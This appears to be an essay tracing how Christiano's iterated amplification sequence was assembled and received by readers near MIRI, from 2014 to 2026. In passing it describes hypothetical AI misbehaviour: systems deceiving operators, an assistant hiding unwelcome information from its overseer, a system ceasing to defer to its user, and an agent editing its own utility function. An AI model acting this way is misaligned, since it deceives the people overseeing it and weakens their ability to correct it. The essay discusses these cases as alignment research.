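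In the comments on *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that summer, Yudkowsky restated the aggregation argument more sharply. He argued that if you can inspect each step of a system's thinking for properties that add up to an intelligent, corrigible and aligned whole, you have already solved alignment and can build such an AI directly. Christiano accepted the first conclusion but not the second, because recognising safe steps doesn't tell you which steps are effective, and the resulting AI might be hopelessly inefficient. This is better than most of his replies in May, since he identifies something that amplification would still have to contribute.

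One reader asked why Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't just meet for a weekend and resolve their disagreement. Another preferred that they argue in public so other people could learn from it. Yudkowsky did not want to put much effort into answering Zhu's FAQ until he knew whether Christiano agreed with it. The FAQ now has a note saying that Christiano had no major disagreements.

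## How the posts were gathered into the Iterated Amplification sequence

In late 2018 Christiano brought together in one sequence ideas that Yudkowsky and Zhu had needed to piece together from separate posts and conversations. The index page of *Iterated Amplification* is dated 29 October 2018, the day the AI Alignment Forum officially launched. The preface followed on 10 November, and 22 more posts came out one at a time until February 2019. Christiano wrote or co-wrote all but two of them. Ajeya Cotra wrote a summary of the scheme, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organisation Ought wrote a post about breaking thought into small tasks.

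According to an early draft of *Iterated Amplification*, a new post would appear every two or three days on average. The first twelve posts, including the preface, appeared in 25 days. After a month's break, the other eleven appeared over about five weeks.

### The five parts

In the first part, Christiano set out the problem, which he warned was "both narrower and broader than you might expect". In the second, he gave the intuitions behind the scheme, which he thought might matter more than the scheme itself. The third part, the core of the sequence, describes iterated amplification. Its first four posts present variants of the same idea, and he advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest and skim the others. The fourth part covers the scheme's "black boxes", the components that researchers still had to fill in. In the fifth, he broke some of those problems down further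 and suggested approaches.

| Part | Post | First published | On the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem statement | "The steering problem" | By 30 December 2014 | 13 November 2018 (announced) |
| | "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" | 7 April 2018 | November 2018 |
| | "An unaligned benchmark" | Uncertain | November 2018 |
| | "Prosaic AI alignment" | 19 November 2016 | November 2018 |
| 2. Basic intuition | "Approval-directed agents" | 1 December 2014 | 22 November 2018 |
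| | "Approval-directed bootstrapping" | Uncertain | 25 November 2018 |
| | "Humans consulting HCH" | 29 January 2016 | 25 November 2018 |
| | "Corrigibility" | June 2017 | 27 November 2018 |
| 3. The scheme | "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" (Cotra) | By 5 March 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| | "Benign model-free RL" | 19 March 2017 | 2 December 2018 |
| | "Factored cognition" (Stuhlmüller) | Uncertain | 5 December 2018 |
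| | "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" | 2018 | 6 January 2019 |
| | "AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification" | October 2017 or later | 9 January 2019 |
| 4. What needs doing | "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" | By 1 July 2018 | 13 January 2019 |
| | "The reward engineering problem" | By 1 July 2018 | 16 January 2019 |
| | "Capability amplification" | 2 October 2016 | 20 January 2019 |
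| | "Learning with catastrophes" | Uncertain | January 2019 |
| 5. Possible approaches | "Thoughts on reward engineering" | Uncertain | 24 January 2019 |
| | "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" | By 1 July 2018 | 28 January 2019 |
| | "Reliability amplification" | 20 October 2016 | 31 January 2019 |
| | "Security amplification" | 26 October 2016 | 6 February 2019 |
| | "Meta-execution" | Late 2016 | 8 February 2019 (announced) |

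Most of the forum dates come from LessWrong's topic page, *Iterated Amplification*. That page gives 1 November 2018 for "Meta-execution", three months before its announced release, possibly because someone created the draft then. The essay itself must date from late 2016, because Christiano listed it in a monthly round-up, *My recent posts*, alongside the essay on prosaic AI. The three posts marked "By 1 July 2018" are ones Zhu had already cited in his FAQ.

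The sequence follows the order of the argument, which often differs from the order in which the posts were written. People who followed the blog read about capability amplification in October 2016, more than five months before "Benign model-free RL" explained how it fitted into the general outline. The sequence presented the outline first and capability amplification seven weeks later. This is easier to follow because a component is hard to judge without knowing what it is for.

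The new order is awkward in one place, where "Prosaic AI alignment", from 2016, comes before "Approval-directed agents", from 2014. Readers learn from the first essay that the goal is to align systems built with known methods. In the second, they find older doubts about black-box search that Christiano has withdrawn in a note, and they have to work out how much of the essay still holds without them.

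The forum dates can also mislead readers. The newcomer who asked in 2021 whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification did so partly because many of the articles were dated 2018, but several were two to four years older.

### What Christiano promised in the preface

In the preface, Christiano described iterated amplification as a possible strategy for using systems trained by gradient descent to build an AI that actually tries to do what people want. He said it was not a "silver bullet" for every problem with AI and was "best understood as a research program rather than a worked out solution". He still considered it the most concrete existing framework for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests.

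These statements are compatible, because the most concrete proposal in a young field can still be very incomplete. With the disclaimer, Christiano also conceded part of Yudkowsky's complaint about free variables, since he was not claiming to have a finished design. His central claim, that each generation of agents could oversee the training of the next, was also conditional on several hopes.

He wrote for people who wanted a fairly detailed understanding. Some knowledge of machine learning, statistics and online learning (methods that learn from data as it arrives) would help, but he told everyone else they could start anyway and skip whatever depended on it. He hoped the sequence would be useful even to readers who never thought about amplification again.

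Christiano told readers who were bored by the first part that they might want to skip it, but that if later parts bored them too, "it's probably not going to get any better". He said some people might prefer to start with the third part and go back when they got lost, and those who already understood the scheme could browse the last two. He also said that the sequence should make sense without following any of its many links. For anyone who had tried to learn the scheme from the blog, that was probably the most useful promise, and it was probably also the hardest to keep because the essays were written years apart.

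### Reprints with notes

Christiano mostly reprinted the old essays, adding notes where his views had changed. The sequence's version of *The Steering Problem* opens almost word for word like the Arbital version. "This document explains" became "This post explains", and a section heading lost its number.

*The steering problem* also existed in a version with a different opening, in which Christiano complained that most work on AI safety moves quickly from a broad, vague problem to a narrow, precise one, such as "What kind of reasoning process trusts itself?" He thought that narrowing the problem too far determined most of the result and created most of the opportunity for error. The example resembles the questions MIRI studied, so readers there could easily have taken it as a comment on their work. The sequence uses a milder opening, which says that most AI research tries to reproduce human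 abilities and asks what one would do with those abilities. This opening suits machine-learning researchers better, but it omits a direct challenge to the readers who most disagreed with him.

"Prosaic AI alignment" also had a new title. Christiano had called it "Prosaic AI control" in his 2016 round-up, where he summarised it as the view that research should first consider AI with no "unknown unknowns".

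The notes only cover the changes Christiano remembered to mark, and they don't make the vocabulary consistent from one year to the next.

### What he left out

An earlier draft of *Iterated Amplification* had two more posts in its fifth part, "Universality and security amplification" and "Approval-maximizing representations", and Zhu's FAQ as an appendix. The final index includes none of the three, and there is no explanation in the preface.

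The sequence also omits other posts that Zhu cited in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. The most surprising omission is "The informed oversight problem", because much of Christiano's defence against Yudkowsky depended on solving that problem. The sequence does include two posts on reward engineering, which concern the overseer's job more generally. According to Zhu, the part of the agenda Christiano was working on most in mid-2018 was getting comprehensible descriptions of a system's thinking. Two of the three posts Zhu recommended on this topic are missing altogether, and the third is the one Christiano cut from the draft.

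He also left out "Of humans and universality thresholds", the post that Zhu cited for the claim that a fairly ordinary reasoner can eventually work out almost anything. Zhu illustrated it with Fermat's last theorem, a famously difficult result in mathematics. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. If each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress a hundred times slower, someone with an IQ of 120 would need

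2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

The sum is right, but it applies only if the weaker thinker is just slower and never gets stuck. Yudkowsky doubted this when he asked whether people with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire. The sequence does not include the post that Zhu recommended on this dispute.

The index contains none of the main criticisms either. Yudkowsky's critique is absent, and so are the three prize-winning entries.

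A reader commented under the preface that "Security amplification" and "Meta-execution" seemed to belong to the sequence but were missing from the overview. The reader quoted a notice under one post announcing "Security amplification" for 2 February, and another under "Security amplification" announcing "Meta-execution" for 8 February. The early draft includes both posts, so Christiano had planned them from the start. The reader was therefore probably right, and the omission seems to have been accidental. Copies of *Iterated Amplification* from October 2025 and August 2026 list both posts, so somebody has since fixed the index. Before the fix, anyone following the overview would have stopped after "Reliability amplification" and missed the discussion of deliberate attacks on the system.

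### What other people had to explain

Several readers had already tried to piece the scheme together from the scattered posts. Their explanations show which misunderstandings the posts had caused or were likely to cause.

Cotra's short summary appeared on Christiano's blog by 5 March 2018, and Zhu recommended it as an introduction. Cotra explained that people can direct amplification in Christiano's scheme and decide how to use their assistants as they go, so it need not be a fixed algorithm like AlphaGo Zero's search, although the comparison between the two might suggest otherwise. Christiano later qualified this, saying that the human was not essential and that the process might start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead.

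Vaniver (2018) wrote *My confusions with Paul's agenda* in response to the prize announcement. He took the argument for safety to be a kind of induction, in which developers take a small step they know is good and repeat it until they have gone a long way. He doubted that anybody could know a small step was good. For example, an early assistant might learn to hide distressing information because its overseer preferred reports without it. If every later system inherited this habit, the whole series would have a permanent blind spot.

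In 2019 Vaniver wrote that he now thought Christiano's hope was that each small piece would have an incentive to answer its question honestly, and that the pieces would exchange messages in plain English that an operator could read. He no longer took Christiano to mean that small aligned pieces would add up to a large aligned system, but he still thought his earlier points were "correct objections to the thing I was hallucinating Paul meant".

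His misreading was understandable, since Christiano had argued by induction in "Benign model-free RL" that each agent in the series would be benign. The blind-spot example also remains valid after the correction, because an honest system can only report what it notices.

Zhu's July 2018 FAQ addresses a confusion about the term HCH. Most people used it for what Zhu called weak HCH, a tree of people who can only pass questions down and answers up. By then Christiano meant strong HCH, in which people can also talk to each other directly and share a memory. Zhu thought a weak HCH would have trouble designing a rocket if the person in it knew no calculus. He thought a strong one could build up the knowledge in its shared memory, with people working "much like ants in an ant colony", though he was unsure of the details.

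cousin_it's unanswered question about people who each have one day and don't know calculus is also a much stronger objection to weak HCH than to strong HCH. But the sequence includes the post that defines weak HCH and leaves out "Strong HCH". The closest substitute is "Meta-execution", the last post and one of the two that were missing from the overview.

By 1 October 2019, nearly eight months after the sequence ended, Wei Dai (2019) had collected eleven entries in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification). Several of them concern the phrase "short-term preferences". Christiano used it to mean what the user would want to happen in the near term if they had a long time to think about it, though many people would take it to mean whatever the user wants right now. One commenter compared this with a chess program, whose short-term preference is its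 quick first guess at the next move and whose short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a long search.

This affects how safe the scheme looks. Wei Dai pointed out that a system could correctly learn that its user currently wants to stay in control, wrongly infer that the user would think differently on reflection, and then stop deferring. He also called the phrase "corrigible to the user" very misleading, because a real product would also have to satisfy its developer and perhaps law enforcement.

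The meaning of "act-based" had also changed. As Wei Dai understood it, the term first described an AI that tries to do the kind of thing a person would do. Most people later used it for an AI that serves short-term preferences on reflection, which he thought no longer sounded particularly act-based. Christiano had left "Act based agents" out of the sequence, so new readers didn't see its phrase "narrow preferences", which commenters understood he no longer endorsed. But anyone who came across "act-based" in a discussion still had to look up the old post.

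Chi Nguyen's account, published in August 2020, is the longest of the five, at 39 minutes' reading time. Nguyen wrote it the previous summer in about four weeks, without a background in machine learning, and Christiano reviewed part of it. Nguyen printed his comments next to the passages they corrected, so the misunderstandings are easy to see. Nguyen presented the scheme as a safe version of self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. Christiano replied that it had no special connection with self-play and that he wanted to compete with deep learning in general. The mistake probably came from the AlphaGo Zero comparison. Nguyen also wrote that corrigibility implies an AI is trying to do what its user wants. Christiano replied that he didn't really think this was true, though he might well have said it.

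### Whether readers were less confused afterwards

Some people did come to understand the scheme. A later reviewer of Zhu's FAQ said it was the first time they had understood the whole agenda rather than parts of it, and that this had contributed to their decision to work on it. But the FAQ came out four months before the sequence and was not included in the final index, so the review is evidence that Zhu explained the scheme well, not that the sequence did.

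Wei Dai's list is similar. Each entry links to the discussion where he thought the matter had been cleared up, usually an exchange with Christiano or another reader. He started the list because he kept losing track of those exchanges and falling back into confusions he had already resolved. After reading one new clarification, he had a strong feeling that Christiano had told him the same thing before. He also noted that, even with the posts reprinted, the existing writing, including a post on reward engineering, did not explain that using reinforcement learning for distillation raises an outer alignment problem, meaning that the score used in training might not match what people want.

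Some readers were still confused about the scheme itself, as well as its terminology. One commenter on the list had gone back and forth on the main reason to expect the scheme to avoid catastrophe. The candidates were that the process starts from safe human judgment and amplification preserves it, that corrigible systems tend to become more corrigible, and that researchers will invent better ways to prevent rare failures. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had assumed the first and Christiano had replied with the third. Another commenter still could not tell how much of distillation was reinforcement learning and how much was imitation, and quoted a post that the sequence leaves out.

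The sequence's structure didn't help everyone either. One person who had read much of it twice was still confused by the first part, and couldn't see why Christiano introduced the steering problem when it was so similar to his definition of alignment. Nguyen knew the sequence and still thought that no existing resource was both easy to understand and complete. LessWrong's topic page lists at least five basic questions about the scheme from between March 2019 and August 2021, including "How does iterated amplification exceed human abilities?", which is much the same question readers had asked about HCH.

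None of this shows that confusion stayed the same or got worse. The sequence probably attracted new readers, who would ask beginners' questions no matter how good it was, and people who understood it had little reason to post about it. Nobody tested readers before and after. The terms also kept changing, so someone could fully understand the 2018 posts and still be confused by what Christiano wrote in 2019.

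Vaniver comes closest to offering a comparison, because he described his understanding both before and after the sequence. By 2019 his objections had become more specific. He accepted that one could ask the system whether it had split up a question well, but he didn't see how anyone could check the answer. It is much harder to find out which way of thinking gives the best estimates than to find out how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737. If the system judges its methods by those same methods, it may approve of its blind spots. He said a conversation with another researcher had turned some of his confusion into clear disagreement, but that he wouldn't be surprised if he was still confused.

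## What MIRI-adjacent readers said and did

Some readers close to MIRI used parts of Christiano's work well before anyone had a clear account of the whole scheme. The largest example is a research agenda that MIRI published in July 2016, more than two years before the sequence began.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), dated 27 July, the institute announced that about half of its research time would go to a new agenda on machine learning, with the other half staying on agent foundations. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, all at MIRI, wrote the agenda. They chose eight problems, and the first three concern act-based agents:

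- Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training examples do not settle a case, and to ask a person.
- Robust human imitation: training a system to imitate people who are doing difficult tasks.
- Informed oversight: the problem that ALBA faced at every training step.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the first problem with an old story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds.

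MIRI treated the three problems as ways of trading some capability for safety. It thought asking about unclear cases was probably too mild a restriction on its own, and strict imitation of people was probably too inefficient. Informed oversight was the more moderate option. Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing about imitation and oversight two years later.

The other five problems have less to do with Christiano's proposals. They cover goals defined by the state of the world, conservative concepts, small side effects, systems that don't try too hard, and removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators. Solutions to all five are meant to make a system safer while it pursues goals on its own, an approach Christiano hoped to avoid. MIRI gave the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether cats are food. A robot that identifies ambiguity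 asks its owner, while one with conservative concepts assumes cats are not food.

In their introduction, Taylor and colleagues cite one work by Christiano, for the point that alignment techniques have to scale with intelligence. The citation is labeled "2015c", so the reference list must contain at least three of his works from that year. They also write that some of their topics "were inspired by conversations with Paul Christiano". The conversations and the posts covered many of the same topics, so it is impossible to tell which influenced the paper more.

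The agenda is clear evidence that MIRI adopted Christiano's ideas, but weaker evidence that it agreed with him. In the same announcement, MIRI repeated its view that alignment would be much harder without a formal theory of reasoning and decision-making. It intended the new agenda for the case in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends fairly directly from existing machine learning. That case resembles the one in Christiano's essay "Prosaic AI alignment", but he did not publish it until almost four months later. Taylor and colleagues also mention the Atari and Go results, which could have persuaded MIRI without Christiano's essays.

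MIRI's promise of half its time was also only a plan. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a written version of a talk Taylor had given the year before, still described the problems as current work.

### Jessica Taylor

Taylor also wrote an account of why Christiano and MIRI disagreed, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned on 16 February. By "MIRI" she meant the views of Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. She saw the disagreement as being about whether to align "messy" AI, such as a system found by gradient descent, or to develop "principled" AI from something like probability theory.

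She compared intuitions instead of research programmes, since people can often agree that an intuition has some force even if they can't agree on what to work on. She thought both sides accepted that intelligent systems could have silly goals, that they would tend to seek resources and deceive their operators, and that patching one failure usually leads to another. She checked MIRI's side of the list with Soares, who said the intuitions were similar to some of his own.

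| Question | Intuition behind agent foundations | Intuition behind Christiano's approach |
|---|---|---|
| What is good reasoning like? | It may look messy but have simple principles that nobody has found yet | It may be as messy as biology, so systems will have to learn it |
| What should one do about a confusing concept, such as a theory of decision? | Work out what kind of algorithm produces the confusion | See whether serving the user's near-term preferences makes the concept unnecessary |
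| How does one get a capable and safe system? | Design it so that people can explain each thing it does | Take whatever technique works and direct it towards human values |

Minimax, a method for playing games like chess, illustrates the left-hand column. The program chooses the move that leaves it best off if its opponent replies as well as possible. Someone could have invented this by watching how people plan, and anyone can explain why the program made a given move. By contrast, training a neural network to guess which mathematical statements are true doesn't explain how to reason about unproved mathematics.

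Taylor found all the intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She was "still somewhat optimistic" about turning arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones, and pessimistic about the alternatives. She thought Christiano was onto something important with narrow preferences, and pointed readers to his posts on narrow value learning, act-based agents and abstract approval-direction. She expected that a system serving such preferences would not need a solution to decision theory, and said the idea would strongly inform her research in agent foundations. But she would not have been too surprised if the idea turned out to be very messy to formalise.

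Her main doubt was that Christiano had to succeed with every competitive technique, whereas MIRI needed only one good design. Suppose there are twenty such techniques and each has an independent 90% chance of having an aligned version. The chance that all of them do is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%,

while it is almost certain that at least one does. Taylor did not think this was a reason to abandon the approach. If it failed, the failure would probably reveal a specific obstacle, and that would be useful to know.

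Taylor thought Christiano and MIRI had already converged on one question. A system may have to reason about things nobody can check quickly, as astronomers do about distant galaxies, and it needs rules of reasoning that still work in such cases. She reported that Christiano favoured using agent foundations for this problem, though not in the way MIRI was, and admitted that she did not quite understand his approach.

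Within MIRI, Taylor comes closest to meeting this report's test for agreement. She engaged with the posts, helped build an agenda based partly on problems from them, and held some of the same views. She falls just short because she did not say that any of these views had changed, and her use of "still" suggests that she had held at least one of them for some time. She also thanked Christiano, Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein for many conversations, so the posts were not her only source.

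One reader of her account thought that "messy" and "principled" were a false choice, and that nobody could claim to have solved alignment without at least a well-defined mathematical conjecture about what an aligned system is. Christiano answered that people could do without a new theory if they had no reason to expect a system to cause trouble, for instance because it was intelligent only to the extent that it imitated a person. The reader objected that such a system would be merely human, not superintelligent. Someone, very probably Taylor, replied that the choice was indeed a false one and that it was no longer obvious what the real disagreement was. According to AI Impacts' later interview summary, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of his disagreements with MIRI were still "messy" and nobody had made them precise.

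### Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a regular forum contributor who was not on MIRI's staff, explained in a comment on Taylor's account why he was more pessimistic than either side.

His first disagreement was about how much help people need to work out what they really value. MIRI thought they needed a lot, but did not expect this to be what stopped the project. Christiano had begun in 2012 with a person thinking in a fairly safe simulated environment. By the time of Dai's comment, Christiano was imagining people who had to answer possibly hostile messages from superintelligent systems under time pressure. Dai thought almost nobody understood how philosophical progress works. Without experiments or proofs to check their ideas, people's views tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. He expected it to take decades to understand philosophical progress properly, even after somebody found a promising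 approach.

The other disagreement was about how efficient aligned systems should be. Christiano wanted them to match unaligned systems built with the same techniques, and MIRI wanted them to do better. Dai doubted that either goal was feasible, because an aligned system has to include something as complicated as human values, or a human overseer, and so takes more resources to design, maintain and protect.

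He quoted two remarks from Christiano's blog as evidence that Christiano's own confidence was falling. In one, Christiano wrote, "I have become more pessimistic after thinking it through somewhat more carefully." In the other, he said he would probably have to step back and think about the situation more broadly. Christiano replied that he had been talking about one class of algorithms, which model a person and then search for whatever the model rates highest, such as a translation. The remarks therefore show that he had become less confident about a particular problem, not that he had lost faith in the programme.

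The exchange produced one correction. Christiano had written that he wanted to convert any AI system into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work. Dai said this was obviously impossible, if that was what Christiano meant. Christiano conceded that a fixed amount was "too strong" and asked only for extra work that grows more slowly than the project. If the extra work is the square root of the project's size, for example, a project of 100 units needs 10 more (10%), and a project of 10,000 units needs 100 more (1%).

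They made less progress on philosophy. Taylor suggested testing Dai's worry with a crude plan, in which an AI puts some people in a secure box, gains as much power as it can, and after 100 years asks them what to do next. Dai thought other AIs would attack the box, and that a system waiting for slow humans would lose to rivals that merged into stronger systems. Christiano thought the people in the box only needed to be good enough to keep improving, and that guarding them was no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware.

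Christiano then tried to put a limit on how much the dispute mattered. Let P₁ be the chance that humanity learns to coordinate before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to alignment. Let P₂ be the chance that it does so before the next danger after that, which might be a weapon or a philosophical mistake. If there is no later danger, solving alignment is worth 1 − P₁, the chance that coordination would have come too late. If there is one, solving alignment helps only when coordination arrives between the two, and is worth P₂ − P₁. Christiano claimed that

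P₂ − P₁ ≥ ½ × (1 − P₁),

so Dai's worry could at most halve the value of his work.

With P₁ at 20%, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 if P₂ is 60%, but to 0.1 if P₂ is 30%. The result depends on how quickly people would get organised after AI arrives, and Dai said that Christiano's estimate seemed "really high". He also thought the two kinds of danger differed, because aligned and unaligned AIs would mostly both want to prevent a destructive technology. But he thought unaligned AIs could gain by rushing ahead while aligned ones waited for people to settle a philosophical question. Christiano remarked more than once that they seemed to be going round in circles.

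In his comment, Dai engaged seriously with Christiano's ideas without agreeing with them or adopting them. He wrote that he did not understand either side's reasons for being so optimistic, and he wanted people to look for other approaches too. He evidently didn't need to be persuaded to stay engaged, since he kept arguing with Christiano for years, won part of the 2018 prize and later compiled the list of confusions.

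### Daniel Dewey

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave the clearest statement that Christiano's writing affected someone's judgment of MIRI. Dewey did not work at MIRI, but he had talked with its researchers over five years. In 2017 he published an assessment of MIRI's work on what it called highly reliable agent design, which covers decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty and related problems in agent foundations.

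Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that early advanced AI systems would resemble MIRI's formalisms, and noted that few AI researchers he respected were enthusiastic about them. He gave MIRI's work a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it became mature and nobody did much other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research, and thought funding decisions should use that figure.

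He cared most about the alternative called "learning to reason from humans", in which developers train a system to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. He said his views on it were "heavily based on Paul Christiano's writing on this topic", but he did not claim to represent Christiano's whole approach. He quoted the crater passage from "Act based agents". He gave a probability of about 75%, with a question mark after the figure, that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising than MIRI's.

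Dewey named the writing, quoted the argument and gave a number that depended on it. Of the readers here, he comes closest to agreement as this report defines it. But the 20% and 10% figures are two parts of one estimate, and he did not say that he held the higher figure before reading the posts.

Dewey reasoned that a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps people had endorsed, and that people would not endorse a search for strange exceptions. This is the 2014 essay's idea of internal approval-direction, and it is open to the same objection about long chains of reasonable steps. He acknowledged that his arguments were "pretty loose" and that very little research had tested them.

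The assessment mattered because Open Philanthropy advised on large grants. Dewey wanted to support some of MIRI's theoretical work, partly because nobody else was likely to fund it, but he was ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand it. He was ambivalent partly because of Christiano's argument, and partly because he thought MIRI's theory would attract fewer new researchers to the field than other safety work.

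Soares replied for MIRI. He compared early mistakes in AI design to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He did not discuss learning to reason from humans. He said that he was answering only some points and that private discussions were continuing, so the omission is not evidence that he had rejected the idea.

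In the comments, Christiano addressed the worry that his approach had received much less scrutiny than MIRI's. He accepted that more discussion would reveal more problems, but said his approach was much easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing code and pseudocode. He also said that many of his difficulties would appear in MIRI's programme, including how to break thinking into small steps. MIRI's steps had to be simple enough for a computer to follow, such as a single logical deduction, while amplification could use any step a person can perform. He concluded that a solution to agent foundations would also solve capability amplification, but that the reverse was not true.

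A commenter, very probably Wei Dai, did not see how a person could apply a solution from MIRI. That solution might be to search for the action that scores highest on a given utility function, and a person following this instruction would have no utility function to use. Christiano had offered to explain in more detail, but his answer did not settle the question. The commenter accepted that the concreteness of Christiano's ideas might make up for their having been discussed less, and suggested that somebody hold a workshop on them.

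### Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes

Abram Demski was a researcher at MIRI. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018), he considered how to point a system at what people want without giving it a reason to interfere with the pointer. In *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a central work in agent foundations written while he was at MIRI, he discussed the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

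If an agent can edit its own utility function and chooses plans by predicting how its future function will score the results, editing the function may be the easiest way to get a high score. An agent that judges every plan by its current function gains nothing from the edit. Demski suggested that approval-direction works the same way, with the overseer's present judgment in place of the current utility function.

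He also saw two problems, which Steven Byrnes took up in 2026. The first is that no person can examine every plan an AI considers. Someone reviewing one plan a second for sixteen hours a day would get through about 21 million a year. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may be wrong. The second problem is that the substitute knows only what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing new technology, the overseer may not understand the words in the plan, let alone judge it. Christiano had developed amplification largely to deal with this limit.

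Demski used approval-direction to think about a problem of his own, and gave specific reasons why it might not work. This does not show that he had become more confident in Christiano's programme than in MIRI's.

Byrnes is MIRI-adjacent only as a regular contributor to the forums. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, from March 2026, he tries to defend Christiano's 2014 idea of approval-directed agents without relying on iterated amplification, the scheme Christiano later built around it. He does not think systems made by iterated amplification would ever be powerful enough to matter much, and expects them to be about as relevant to the problem of superintelligence as search engines. He bases this partly on earlier objections by Yudkowsky and on his own argument that a system cannot learn through imitation how to keep learning.

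One commenter doubted Yudkowsky's case against amplification because GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The commenter suspected that the argument either proved too much or showed only that the resulting superintelligence would not be aligned. The example is suggestive, but an ordinary commercial model's success is weak evidence about a system trained under Christiano's restrictions.

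Byrnes defends approval-direction with an example from human psychology. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex is proud of being honest. Alex could successfully trick Hugh into admiring him, but when he considers doing so, he immediately imagines Hugh disapproving, and the plan seems bad to him. Byrnes thinks this happens because the brain has an inborn reward for actions that people we admire would approve of. If so, a mind can be generally intelligent and still judge plans by whether somebody would approve of them now.

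This shows that the arrangement is possible in people, at least some of the time. It does not remove Demski's first problem, because Alex follows his own picture of Hugh. A commenter asked what would correct the picture if it drifted from what was good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and that the post did not offer one. Another question was whether people really overcome the second problem, since the cleverest may prefer mathematics because other people can check it. Byrnes did not think this was related to his point, though he granted that using humans as proof that safe AI is possible needed many caveats.

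He clearly adopted approval-direction more than eleven years after the essay, and he thinks "there might be something" to it. The posts on amplification don't seem to have reduced his long-standing scepticism about it.

### Credit for the writing

MIRI-adjacent readers gave credit to four of Christiano's ideas: the need for techniques that scale, the case for narrow preferences, the broad basin of attraction around corrigibility, and the use of an overseer's current judgment. None of them said they had changed their mind because of a list of objections, an admission of uncertainty or a published correction.

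The closest any of these readers came to praising Christiano's style was to concede that his concreteness might make up for less discussion. That concession was a reply to a point Christiano had made about himself, and it concerned how detailed the proposal was. The reviewer who decided to work on the agenda credited Zhu's FAQ, and Wei Dai complained about the writing itself.

Taylor thought Christiano's approach looked so optimistic partly because of his strategy. He expected to find either a solution or a clear reason why none existed, so he kept aiming for a very good solution until he found such a reason. A reader who took the tone of the posts as a forecast would therefore have overestimated how likely he thought he was to succeed.

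More praise and persuasion may have occurred in conversations that left no record. Wei Dai found it "kind of strange" that so few people had commented on Christiano's ideas online. He asked MIRI to invite him to any future workshops on them, in case most of the discussion was happening in person.
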